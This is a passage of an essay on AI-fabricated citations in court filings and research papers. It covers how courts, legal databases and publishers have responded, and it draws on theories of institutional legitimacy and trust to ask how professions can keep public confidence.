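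The Florida rule may not change lawyers' behaviour much. The lawyers in *Mata* already had a duty to make a reasonable inquiry before they signed, and they ignored it. The rule also covers only state courts, while roughly 720 of the 1,058 American cases that UNC Law Library cites from Charlotin's database in early June 2026 were federal. Because of this limit, researchers could compare errors by Florida lawyers in state and federal courts before and after June 15. However, state judges might now write about more errors because their power to punish them is clearer.

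Legal databases have had more visible success in stopping a fake case from spreading. After Castel attached the text of "Varghese" to his decision in *Mata*, the two main American databases, Westlaw and Lexis, imported it as though it contained real law and added links to its citations. According to UNC Law Library, both replaced the text within days with an image that had no links and couldn't be searched. They now put a warning at the top of decisions that discuss suspected fakes. By June 2026, Lexis had recorded 289 citations of *Mata* by other courts, but only one court had cited "Varghese", in a decision about disciplining a lawyer. The case was notorious, so this doesn't show that the databases will stop every fake from spreading equally well.

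In research, the best evidence that checking works is Naddaf and Quill's report that publishers seem to stop a large share of suspect references before publication. Journal policies on suspect references in published papers have had much less effect, because publishers have rarely acted on those papers.

Adopting an AI policy isn't enough, since King Features, Ars Technica and Sullivan & Cromwell all had rules on AI that someone broke. For Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences*, 2,039 Americans looked at one short newsroom item that helped people understand AI. Afterwards, 48% said they trusted the newsroom more, 43% about the same and 7% less. But nobody saw an item on another subject for comparison, and a useful item about tax returns might have raised trust just as much. No newsroom in the survey was recovering from an AI error, either.

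### What makes people accept a profession's authority

In 1995, the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. An institution has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it serves their interests, and moral legitimacy when they think it does the right thing in the right way. It has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted and hardly consider alternatives.

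Fabricated citations threaten cognitive legitimacy in particular. Before 2023, few people who read a court filing wondered whether the cases in it existed. Rules like Florida's can show that the courts insist on honest work, which supports moral legitimacy, but they also make it plain that readers can no longer assume a cited case exists. Suchman thought taken-for-granted acceptance was the most durable kind once an institution had it, but the hardest to create deliberately. Courts may therefore persuade people that citations are reliable again without getting them to take that reliability for granted.

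For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their experiences with the police and courts. Whether they saw these authorities as legitimate depended more on how fairly they felt treated than on whether they got the result they wanted. They cared about having a chance to explain their side and about dealing with honest, unbiased officials.

Invented precedents in a judgment are a serious failure by this standard. A losing party who argued from real law has reason to feel that the court did not listen. Tyler's findings support the Supreme Court of India's decision to set aside rulings based on invented precedents, even when the outcome might have been correct. They also suggest that uneven penalties could harm the courts unless judges explain why one lawyer gets a warning and another a large fine. However, Tyler asked people about their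 own experiences, and most people know about AI errors only from the news.

The state lets a profession discipline its own members and control who may practise, and expects it to protect the public in return. If lawmakers decide that the profession is protecting its members instead, they can take those powers away. American accountants lost some of these powers after the energy company Enron collapsed. Their profession's disciplinary system had failed to prevent Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, from colluding in the fraud. In 2002, Congress created an independent board to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies, who had largely policed themselves until then.

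So far, AI errors have not caused any profession to lose authority as accountants did. Even the Supreme Court of India left the Bar Council to write the new disciplinary rules for advocates. But the accountants' case shows that a profession can lose some of its authority quickly, whatever its standing in opinion polls, because lawmakers make that decision. The public penalties imposed on lawyers are at least evidence that someone enforces the profession's standards. Scientific publishers would find it harder to show that theirs are enforced while so many papers with invented references remain uncorrected.

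### Whether to advertise the problem

Public discipline can reassure people who know about AI errors and alarm those who don't. Suppose that news of a crackdown raises trust in lawyers by 0.2 points among people who had already heard about fabricated citations, and lowers it by 0.1 points among everyone else. If 12% had heard, the share who knew about psychology's crisis in the German experiment, average trust falls by about 0.06 points. It rises only if more than a third had heard. A profession trying to maximise trust might therefore wait until a problem was well known before discussing it.

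That would be a poor reason for silence, because trust is useful to clients only when the people they trust deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this argument in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She thought people should worry less about whether trust was declining and more about whether they were placing it well, which amounts to a case for calibrated trust.

O'Neill also doubted that publishing more information automatically helps, since people need information they can judge. A client can't tell from an AI policy on a law firm's website whether anyone follows it. A filing that links every citation to the real decision is much more useful, because the client can check a few of the links.

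The evidence justifies some distrust, but more of the systems meant to catch professionals' errors than of individual professionals. Only a small share of papers contain invented references, so readers who had assumed all references were real should be only slightly more suspicious of any one paper. They have better grounds for doubting peer review, since most of the invented references in the preprints that Zhao and colleagues followed survived into the journal versions.

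Too much distrust is also harmful, because people who give up on lawyers may end up filing fabricated citations themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that people who represent themselves in court have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.
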